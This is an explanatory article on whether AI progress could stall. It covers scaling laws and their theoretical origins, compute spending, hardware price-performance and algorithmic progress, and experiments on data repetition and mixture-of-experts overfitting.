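# Could AI progress stall? Scaling-law breakdown and stagnant compute prices as a forecasting scenario

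## What would have to stall, and the quantities behind the claim

AI systems such as ChatGPT run on models, which are very large mathematical functions that developers fit to data instead of programming by hand. Developers train a model by feeding it examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce its errors. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which researchers call compute and count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train new models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from developers spending more, and a smaller part from better hardware.

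Two trends have made spending on AI compute worthwhile. Models trained with more compute were better by fairly predictable amounts, and each dollar bought more compute over time. In the stall scenario, extra compute stops helping much, compute stops getting cheaper, or both. AI capabilities could still improve, because developers can also raise their budgets and improve their methods.

### Scaling laws

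A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls predictably as its parameters, training data and compute grow. For language models, the error is usually loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text on average. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every next word, so the quantity of interest is reducible loss, the part a better model could remove.

These laws typically relate proportional changes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss. Starting from 1, the loss falls to 0.80, then 0.64, then 0.51. Each improvement is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute, even though the law holds exactly. Diminishing returns are part of a scaling law, so they are not evidence against it. A scaling law breaks down when more compute yields clearly less improvement than the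 past relationship predicts, as when the next tenfold increase removes a twentieth of the loss instead of a fifth.

Scaling laws could break down. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe them as trends in past data, "not immutable rules", in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They add that the theories that partly explain these laws do not guarantee practically useful gains from further scaling. A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at the tasks its users want done.

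### Three places to spend compute

Developers spend compute at several points in a model's life, and each has its own returns.

Pre-training comes first and is traditionally the largest stage. The model learns to predict text or other data from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training. The most important part of post-training here is reinforcement-learning (RL) training, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success, such as producing a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. The finished model consumes inference compute each time someone uses it. A "reasoning" model consumes a lot because it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers.

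For most of the past decade, "scaling" meant bigger pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. A claim that scaling has broken down therefore needs to specify which kind. Returns to pre-training could flatten while RL training and longer reasoning continue to improve capabilities. However, Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reasoning appear to generalise less well than gains from pre-training, and they expect the fastest progress where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics.

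### From money to effective compute

Price-performance is the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar spent on hardware buys. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. A chip's price alone is a poor guide to price-performance. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. "Stagnant compute prices" means that performance per dollar stops rising, regardless of chip prices.

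With that, the compute in a training run is an accounting identity:

$$C = S \times P$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $S$ is the money spent on the run and $P$ is the number of FLOP that each dollar buys. Here $S$ covers the cost of the chip time that the run uses up, so a longer run counts as more spending. Some analysts keep duration separate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) multiplies the purchase price of the computing cluster by its performance per dollar and then by the length of the run. In the median projection those three factors grow about 3-fold, 1.3-fold and 1.13-fold a year, which multiplies out to 4.4, close to the 4.6-fold trend that the projection assumes. Keeping duration apart has one advantage, which is that duration has a ceiling. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects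 frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

Physical compute is only part of the story, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress is any change in method that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If a new technique needs a third of the compute, every FLOP is worth three of the old ones. Effective compute puts the two together:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times C = A \times S \times P$$

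with $A$ as the multiplier from better methods. It is much harder to pin down than the other terms. Nobody sells algorithmic progress by the unit, so researchers infer it from how much less compute later models need for the same result, and the existing estimates that Epoch AI cites run from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

The cost of running an AI system at a given level of ability is a separate quantity from the price of compute, and it has fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen around 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so it could account for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the decline (in logarithms, which the next part explains). The rest must come from other sources, including better methods. AI could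 therefore keep getting cheaper to use for years after chips stop improving.

The output also needs a unit, and a common one is the time horizon, introduced by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. At that rate, a one-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for frontier models as of February 2026, with the caveat that the figure applies to software tasks at partial reliability and does not imply equal autonomy in other work.

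### Reading off each factor's share

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add:

$$\log(\text{effective compute}) = \log S + \log P + \log A$$

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and compute per dollar by 1.43, training compute grows by their product, 5. In base-10 logarithms, that is 0.54 plus 0.16, or about 0.70 a year. Each factor's share of growth is its logarithm divided by that total.

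Those numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current rates, reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, which implies that compute per dollar grows 1.43-fold. The directly measured rate for chips is 1.49-fold. These figures cover different periods, so the identity holds only roughly, but the small discrepancy changes little. Spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in training compute and cheaper computation for about 22%.

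A second decomposition gives a similar result. Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips per run (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth. Better hardware supplies only about a quarter of the growth in both decompositions, though the results should not match exactly because one uses performance per dollar and the other performance per chip.

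Adding algorithmic progress requires picking a number. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is about 2.8-fold a year. With that value:

| Factor | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year | Share of growth in effective compute | Share if budgets are flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a run ($S$) | 3.5× | 0.54 | 47% | 0% |
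| Compute per dollar ($P$) | 1.43× | 0.16 | 13% | 26% |
| Better methods ($A$) | 2.8× | 0.45 | 39% | 74% |

The algorithmic row is soft. With the lowest and highest estimates above, its share of current growth would be 27% or 51%.

Stagnant hardware price-performance would do modest harm while budgets are growing fast and much more harm once they level off. While developers spend 3.5 times as much each year, training compute grows 5-fold a year, and it would still grow 3.5-fold if price-performance stopped improving. Budgets cannot multiply like that forever, since they would eventually outgrow the companies and then the economies that pay for them. Once they level off, only cheaper computation can make training runs bigger. Compute then grows 1.43-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about six and a half years instead of the current 17 months or so. If price-performance has stagnated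 as well, training compute stops growing.

### Four different failures

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the time horizon as a function of effective training compute. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the growth rate of the horizon, and splitting compute into money and price-performance turns their result into

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_S + g_P + g_A)$$

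Each $g$ is a logarithmic growth rate, $Y$ is the time horizon, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the horizon. The equation allows four ways for progress to slow, which are often conflated in arguments about a stall.

*More compute helps less.* This is the scaling-law breakdown, a fall in $\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ multiplies everything in the bracket, halving it would halve the effect of new money, cheaper chips and better methods. The equation treats every improvement in method as extra compute, but some new methods change the returns to compute. Training models to reason created a new way of turning compute into performance, and a future technique might do the same after today's returns have diminished.

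*Compute stops getting cheaper.* In this case $g_P$ goes to zero, which at current rates removes about 13% of the growth in effective compute if the other terms stay the same.

*Spending stops growing.* Here $g_S$ goes to zero, which would be the largest single loss in the table. Developers would still be spending enormous sums, but they would no longer spend several times more each year, and that yearly increase drives growth in compute.

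*Algorithmic progress dries up.* Here $g_A$ goes to zero, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy improvements.

The scenario's name covers only the first two of these, but its effect depends heavily on the other two. If compute prices stagnated but investors kept increasing their funding, training runs would still grow quickly. If returns to scaling fell only mildly and researchers had a series of good ideas, capabilities might hardly slow.

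The failures are also not independent. In the "conservative" case of Epoch AI's projection, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then keep investment flat, for example because AI progress has disappointed them. In that example, falling returns to compute would cause spending to stop growing. Epoch AI also notes, without modelling it, that high investment in AI may encourage work on better hardware, so flat budgets could slow hardware improvement too.

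The link from compute to algorithmic progress is the most disputed. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is experimental compute, $\lambda$ measures how much it speeds up discovery, and a positive $\beta$ means that percentage improvements get harder to find as methods get better. When $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. If experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress and the growth rate of the time horizon. If $E$ stops growing, $A$ continues to rise, but by a smaller percentage each year.

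The model's weak point is its assumption that compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers, whose growing numbers could keep methods improving when compute growth slows. The assumption also excludes software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress quickens without more compute. If AI will soon do much of the research, a compute slowdown would limit progress much less than this equation implies. Forecasters who think experiments are the bottleneck will expect the failures to arrive together, so they should give a joint failure a higher probability than the product of the four separate probabilities.

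### Stall or slowdown, scenario or forecast

In a stall, frontier capabilities stop rising, while in a slowdown they keep rising at a clearly lower rate. Under the equation above, a true stall is hard to produce. It requires either that $\gamma$ fall to about zero, so that no amount of effective compute helps, or that growth in spending, price-performance and methods nearly stop at the same time. If only one of the three stops growing, the result is a slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the two outcomes, with one scenario in which capabilities stay largely as they are and another in which they improve incrementally. The Government Office for Science does not include a stall among its trajectories; in the least advanced future it considers, progress has slowed.

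Both publications offer scenarios, which are coherent "what if" stories for testing plans. Unlike forecasts, these scenarios have no probabilities attached. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their scenarios plausible without saying how likely each one is, so the fact that a stall is one of the four does not mean it has a one-in-four chance. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work.

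Some studies combine scenarios with forecasts. Epoch AI's projection gives 80% confidence intervals for each of its scenarios, so it makes a forecast within each one. The intervals reflect only the inputs that all the scenarios share, such as hardware price-performance and the length of training runs. They give a range of outcomes if investment levels off, but not the probability that it will.

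## Theory: why bigger training runs give better models, and what could end that

A claim that scaling has broken down needs a precise law to measure it against. The usual one comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their losses with the formula

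$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss at the end of pre-training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. $E$ is the floor, the unavoidable part of the loss. The term $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. (This $A$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the earlier multiplier for better methods.) Reducible loss is the sum of the two penalties.

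### From the formula to returns on compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade a larger model against more text. At the best split, a 1% larger model would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text would, because otherwise the developer could gain by shifting compute from one to the other. In symbols,

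$$\frac{aA}{N^a} = \frac{bB}{D^b}$$

The two penalties therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, which means that they shrink at the same rate. If $N$ grows as $C^p$, then $D$ grows as $C^{1-p}$, and equal rates require $ap = b(1-p)$. That gives $p = b/(a+b)$, and so

$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

DeepMind's original constants were slightly off because its fitting software had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found a better fit. (Chinchilla is the model that DeepMind built using the law.) The corrected exponents are $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$, compared with 0.3392 and 0.2849 originally. This raises the compute exponent $ab/(a+b)$ from 0.155 to 0.178. Tenfold compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.178}$, or 0.66, which is a 34% reduction. The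 original constants give a 30% reduction.

With the remaining constants ($E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$ corrected; 1.6934, 406.4 and 410.7 original), the formula also gives the loss itself:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, corrected | Total loss, corrected | Reducible loss, original | Total loss, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.207 | 1.900 |
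| $10^{25}$ | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.145 | 1.838 |
| $10^{26}$ | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.101 | 1.795 |
| $10^{27}$ | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.071 | 1.764 |

These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the best model for $10^{24}$ FLOP would have about 96 billion. If the law holds, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute with the corrected constants and 88 times with the original ones. At the current fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would take 2.4 to 2.8 years. If budgets levelled off and compute grew only 1.43-fold a year, it would take 11 to 12.5 years, not counting any gains from better methods.

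### Four meanings of breakdown

Because diminishing returns are part of the law, "breakdown" has to mean something more, and people use it for at least four different things.

One way scaling could seem to end is that loss gets close to its floor, $E$. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, $E$ already makes up 93% of the total loss on the corrected constants, so ten times as much compute lowers the total by only 2.4%. The scaling law still holds, but the curve looks flat, and someone who fitted a power law without a floor would conclude that scaling had failed. The floor can also move. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on reliability for each task and divides the shortfall into ambiguity in the task itself and uncertainty that more context would resolve, so giving a model the relevant documents can help even when more training can't.

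A smaller exponent would change the scaling law itself. If the compute exponent fell from 0.178 to 0.05, using ten times as much compute would remove 11% of the reducible loss instead of 34%.

The data term can also bind. If developers run out of new text, $D$ stops growing and extra compute can only go into parameters, so the penalty $B/D^b$ stays where it is. Take the corrected constants and the best model for $10^{24}$ FLOP, which trains on 1.7 trillion tokens. With the text fixed at that amount, three successive tenfold increases in compute remove 28%, 18% and 10% of the reducible loss, and no model of any size gets below a total of 1.887. (How much text is left is a matter for the projections of inputs.)

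Finally, loss can keep falling without useful gains. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a proof is valid or a program runs. In the earlier equation for the time horizon, this would be a fall in $\gamma$ with no change in the loss curve. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a result that points this way for factual answers. Between Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the initial knowledge gap on one test of long answers fell from 63% to 38%, while degradation over the answer rose from 14% to 49%. But the share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 37% to 52%, so the larger model was better on balance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that hallucination and poor use of long inputs persist at any scale, though both could still become rarer.

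### Why loss follows a power law

Theories of where the power law comes from differ on which of these failures to expect.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) relates scaling to the geometry of data. Real data have many coordinates but vary along a much smaller number of independent directions, $d$, called the intrinsic dimension. A model in effect divides the space of inputs into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of every region takes $2^d$ times as many regions, and therefore $2^d$ times the parameters or data, so the scaling exponent is proportional to $1/d$. This regime, which the paper calls resolution-limited, has no end point, but gains are slow when $d$ is high.

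The other regime, variance-limited scaling, applies when one resource is fixed and the other becomes very large. The loss then approaches a limit set by the fixed resource, and the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the growing resource (or to the network's width, if model size is what grows). This is the same limit as the binding data term, but derived from general assumptions instead of a fit. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that in simpler linear models the two kinds of scaling always occur together, with the resolution-limited exponent for the scarce resource and the variance-limited exponent for the plentiful one. On this account, improvement from training plateaus when one input stops growing, and otherwise continues.

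Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead treat knowledge as a long list of discrete skills, or "quanta", which a model learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose that the $k$-th skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+q)}$. Once a model has learned the first $n$ skills, its reducible loss is roughly the combined frequency of the rest:

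$$L - E \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+q)} \approx \frac{n^{-q}}{q}$$

If $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss is a power law in model size. Scaling then works as long as there are skills left to learn, but each new skill is rarer than the last. Whether this is a problem depends on how valuable the rare skills are, and a skill's frequency in text is a poor guide to its value. A mathematician might need a skill that matters only once in a billion tokens. The evidence for the quanta model is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that skill frequencies in a language model match the observed exponent, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

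Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, connects the geometric account with the quanta hypothesis. He models data as points that link at random into clusters. Below a critical density of links, the clusters behave like separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, which supports the quanta hypothesis. Above that density, one large cluster dominates and the geometric account applies.

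In all three accounts the exponent depends on the data, so it could change when the data change. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input distribution strongly affected the exponent. A developer who runs out of ordinary web text and switches to other material might therefore see returns get worse or better.

Superposition leads to a different expectation, that loss falls in inverse proportion to a model's width. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. It stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and interfere. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in a toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The typical overlap shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and loss depends on the square of the overlap. The resulting inverse relationship between loss and width held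 for a wide range of concept frequencies, unless the frequencies were very skewed. In four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling is "reaching its limits" because widening models is inefficient, not because widening stops reducing loss.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) extend this into a broader theory, arguing that generic features of today's models fix all the exponents. One such feature is the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the softmax makes the training signal fade so that loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Loss from limited width is inversely proportional to width, and loss from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth,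 which together give an exponent of 1/3 for model size. Putting $a = b = 1/3$ into the compute formula gives a compute exponent of 1/6, so tenfold compute removes 32% of the reducible loss, which is between the two Chinchilla figures.

If Liu and Gore are right, the exponent will stay the same as long as developers keep the same basic design, and new methods within that design will only cut the compute needed by a constant factor. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification, and their evidence is stronger for training time than for width and depth.

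Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) supported the rival view in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the data exponent, with no free parameters, from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with longer context. The predictions matched training runs on a dataset of simple stories and one of Wikipedia text. Liu and Gore reply that the predicted exponents, 0.14 to 0.19, fit early training, and that later training follows a steeper law near 1/3. If so, each theory might be right about a different stage of training. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* reproduced the 1/3 exponent in toy models but described the origins of scaling laws as still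 "debated".

The dispute matters in practice because the two camps disagree about the effect of running out of text. Liu and Gore think pre-training is limited by the number of training steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, going over it again could keep lowering the loss. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to argue that repeated passes create no new rare skills. If so, the data term would limit progress much sooner.

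### Laws that bend

A single power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but some measured curves bend. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues (2022) join several power laws smoothly, so that a curve with $n$ breaks has $n+1$ segments, each with its own exponent. They report that this form extrapolates accurately, though with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve. A gradual break starts to show in the data before it arrives, but a sharp break beyond the largest model trained so far would give almost no warning. The form therefore allows for a breakdown but gives no reason to expect one at a particular scale.

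*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a recent example of curvature. It fits loss against compute as the sum of two power laws and a floor. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so as compute grows, further improvement depends increasingly on the term with the smaller exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw slight curvature in their data.

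Scaling curves can also bend toward improvement, especially when they track task scores. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped the questions in six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. A forecaster who saw only the dip would have wrongly concluded that scaling had stopped helping.

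### Training on model output

Model collapse is the deterioration of models that train on text written by other models. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) cites work that traces collapse to the loss of rare material, which generated text tends to under-represent. If the generated text contains only the $K$ most common skills, the quanta formula implies that a model trained on it follows the usual power law until it has learned all $K$. The loss then stops at a level proportional to $K^{-q}$, however much compute the developer adds, which on a chart would look like a higher floor.

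The argument depends on the assumption that generated text replaces human text. If developers instead add generated text to the human text they already have, the rare material remains but makes up a smaller share of the data. Filtering may also help, since a developer who keeps only generated proofs that a checker has verified can add rare material.

### The argument for a wall

Coveney and Succi argue that returns to scale are already too small to sustain. They use exponents that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, about 0.05 for compute and just under 0.1 for parameters and data. Cutting the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times the resources with an exponent of 0.1, and $10^{20}$ times with 0.05. Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists use even though it converges slowly, takes only 100 times the resources for the same improvement. Coveney and Succi do not think that scaling has hit a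 literal wall, where the exponent changes sign and more resources make the model worse, and they call the exponents "wall-free, for now". They propose that the exponents are low because models learn by producing distributions with fat tails, which make errors average out very slowly.

Their numbers depend heavily on leaving out the loss floor, $E$. The 2020 exponents describe total loss as a pure power law that falls towards zero. With $E$ in the formula, cutting the *reducible* loss tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute using the corrected constants, or about 3 million times using the original ones. Both figures are still enormous, but they are thousands of times smaller than $10^{10}$.

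*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) responds to this objection. It accepts that there may be a floor and calculates a "running exponent", the percentage fall in total loss per percentage increase in resources. As a model grows, the constant floor makes up more of the total loss, so the running exponent falls from 1/3 to 0.1 and below. The algebra is right, but it does not support the conclusion. With the corrected constants, no amount of resources could halve a total loss of 1.96, because the floor is 1.82. The running exponent would be near zero whether a model had stopped learning or had learned nearly everything there was to learn.

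Succi and colleagues also use a geometric rule that the exponent is about $4/d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. They put $d$ at around 100 for language-model data, which would give an exponent of 0.04, whereas the fitted data exponent of 0.37 would need a $d$ of about 11. However, they introduce the rule as a lower bound, which would permit larger exponents. When Bahri and colleagues tested the relationship, it held for artificial data but was less clear for standard datasets.

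Critics also objected that loss is not an error in the sense used in numerical simulation, because nobody needs it to reach zero. Coveney and Succi had partly conceded this by calling loss a "pseudo-metric" and noting that slightly wrong predictions of the next word often do no harm. They also restrict their argument to plain language models and leave out reasoning models. This leaves the economic point that each halving of reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times as much compute. Whether that is sustainable depends on money, hardware and better methods, which the theory of scaling does not cover.

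### Why theory does not give a date

None of these accounts establishes how much compute it would take to reach the point where useful capability stops improving. Even the loss floor, $E$, is uncertain. Its original and corrected values differ by 0.12, nearly as much as the total reducible loss remaining at $10^{24}$ FLOP under the corrected fit. With the original constants, the predicted loss at $10^{26}$ FLOP is 1.795, which is below the corrected floor.

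Even a forecaster who knew the loss curve perfectly would still have to predict capability from loss. Liu and colleagues point out that two models with the same loss may differ in how well they reason or respond to RL training. The formula also leaves out every stage after pre-training.

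## Training experiments: how far the measured laws hold

Theory doesn't determine how large the returns are, so researchers have to measure them. In a controlled scaling experiment, they train a family of models that differ in one input, such as model size or the amount of text, and fit a curve to the results. Because little else changes, they can tell which input made the difference. This is much harder to do with commercial models. Training many frontier-sized models would cost too much, so researchers train small ones and extrapolate.

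### Two laws that disagreed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that most of any added compute should go into bigger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the Chinchilla experiments that parameters and training text should grow equally fast. Pearce and Song (2024) express the disagreement as two exponents in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. The best number of parameters grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$ for Kaplan and as $C^{0.50}$ for Hoffmann. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be 155 times as large and train on 6.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, while both should grow about 32-fold under Hoffmann's.

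Much of the gap came from how Kaplan's group counted parameters. They left out the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back, which make up most of a very small model. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's count omits 93.5% of a 5-million-parameter model but only 8.4% of a 900-million-parameter one. From the smaller model to the larger, the true size grows 174-fold while Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold, so the best model size seems to rise much faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale using Kaplan's counting method and got exponents close to his.

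Hoffmann's analysis also had errors. The fitting software stopped too early, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding in the published constants biased the predictions. The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. The corrected fit agrees with the two other methods in Hoffmann's paper, so the rule of equal growth still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed it.

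A poor training recipe can be mistaken for a breakdown in the scaling law, which matters for claims about a stall. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule would train on too little text, and the waste would grow with the compute budget. Anyone unaware of the mistake would see returns to scale getting worse. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that for a notable 2023 model trained with about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, switching to Hoffmann's rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute.

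### What small runs can hide

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that many of the papers omit details needed to check them.

Of those choices, how thoroughly to tune the hyperparameters seems to matter most. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer picks before training starts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model of 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per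 character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

So a ragged curve among small models may only mean that they were poorly tuned. Poor tuning can also make forecasts too optimistic, because it hurts the smallest models most and makes performance appear to improve faster with size than it does.

Even a well-tuned fit becomes less reliable outside its range. *Skaling* (2026) reports how the Chinchilla formula performs on several sets of training runs. In the four comparisons that reach far outside the fitted range, $R^2$ (the share of the variation the formula explains) is at least 0.95, but the error far outside the range is three to seven times the error inside it.

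### Reading the same text again

If developers run short of new text, they can train on the old text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues published the standard experiment on this in 2023. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which reuses their data, describes models with 7 million to 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 million to 178 billion tokens of distinct text for up to 9,000 passes. Developers remember the finding that up to four passes are nearly as valuable as the same amount of new text, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes it.

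After that the value of each pass fades. Let $U$ be the number of distinct tokens and $r$ the number of repeats after the first pass. The usual formula for the amount of new text that would be equally useful is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r^*\left(1 - e^{-r/r^*}\right)\right]$$

where $r^*$ is a fitted constant. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, the first few repeats count almost fully, but no number of repeats can push effective data above a ceiling, here $U(1 + r^*)$. Take $r^* = 15$ as a round illustrative value. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and endless passes are worth 16 times.

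With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the optimal amount of training text grows roughly as the square root of compute. Four passes over the same text would let compute grow about 15-fold before text ran short again, which would take 1.7 years if compute grows fivefold a year. At the ceiling, compute could grow at most about 300-fold, which would take three and a half years. Repetition can therefore postpone a data shortage by a few years at the current pace, and by much longer if compute growth slows.

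The measurements are noisy, however. Muennighoff's group ran 18 of their settings more than once, and the losses usually agreed to within about 0.03. In three settings they differed by 0.17 to 0.36, which is as large as the typical error of any formula that *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted to the data. The formula also levels off but never turns down, whereas real models can overfit, memorising the repeated text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

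Overfitting is a bigger problem for mixture-of-experts models, which have recently become the dominant design. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model saves compute by using only some of its parameters, the active ones, for each token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ordinary "dense" ones at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters (up to 8.5 billion in total). They kept the total amount of training text fixed while reducing how much of it was distinct.

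The dense models got slightly worse at 8 passes and much worse beyond 64. The mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at 4 passes, and at 32 they performed worse than the dense models that they beat on fresh text. The size of the decline depended on total parameters, not active ones. Jha and colleagues suggest that because the router settles early in training, each expert keeps training on the same small share of the text and memorises it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped a lot. With enough of it, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, though no method matched training on new text.

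Jha and colleagues also tested whether strict filtering is worth the repetition it causes. Their filter kept less than a fortieth of the raw web text. Training on the raw text once beat training on the filtered text 32 times, and they expect an intermediate level of filtering to beat both. A developer short of good text may do better by including some lower-quality text.

The four-pass rule comes from training runs that repeat all of their data. Developers often repeat only the scarce data, such as German text, and mix it with fresh data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* treats this as a structurally different case. In Jha's experiments, adding fresh web text reduced the harm from repeating academic papers but not from repeating code.

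Other training methods may get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when text is fixed, training several models separately and combining their predictions reaches a lower loss in the limit than making one model ever larger. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion language models, an alternative to models that write one token at a time, learn substantially more from each distinct token. Developers could use methods like these to keep lowering loss with more compute after the standard recipe stops working.

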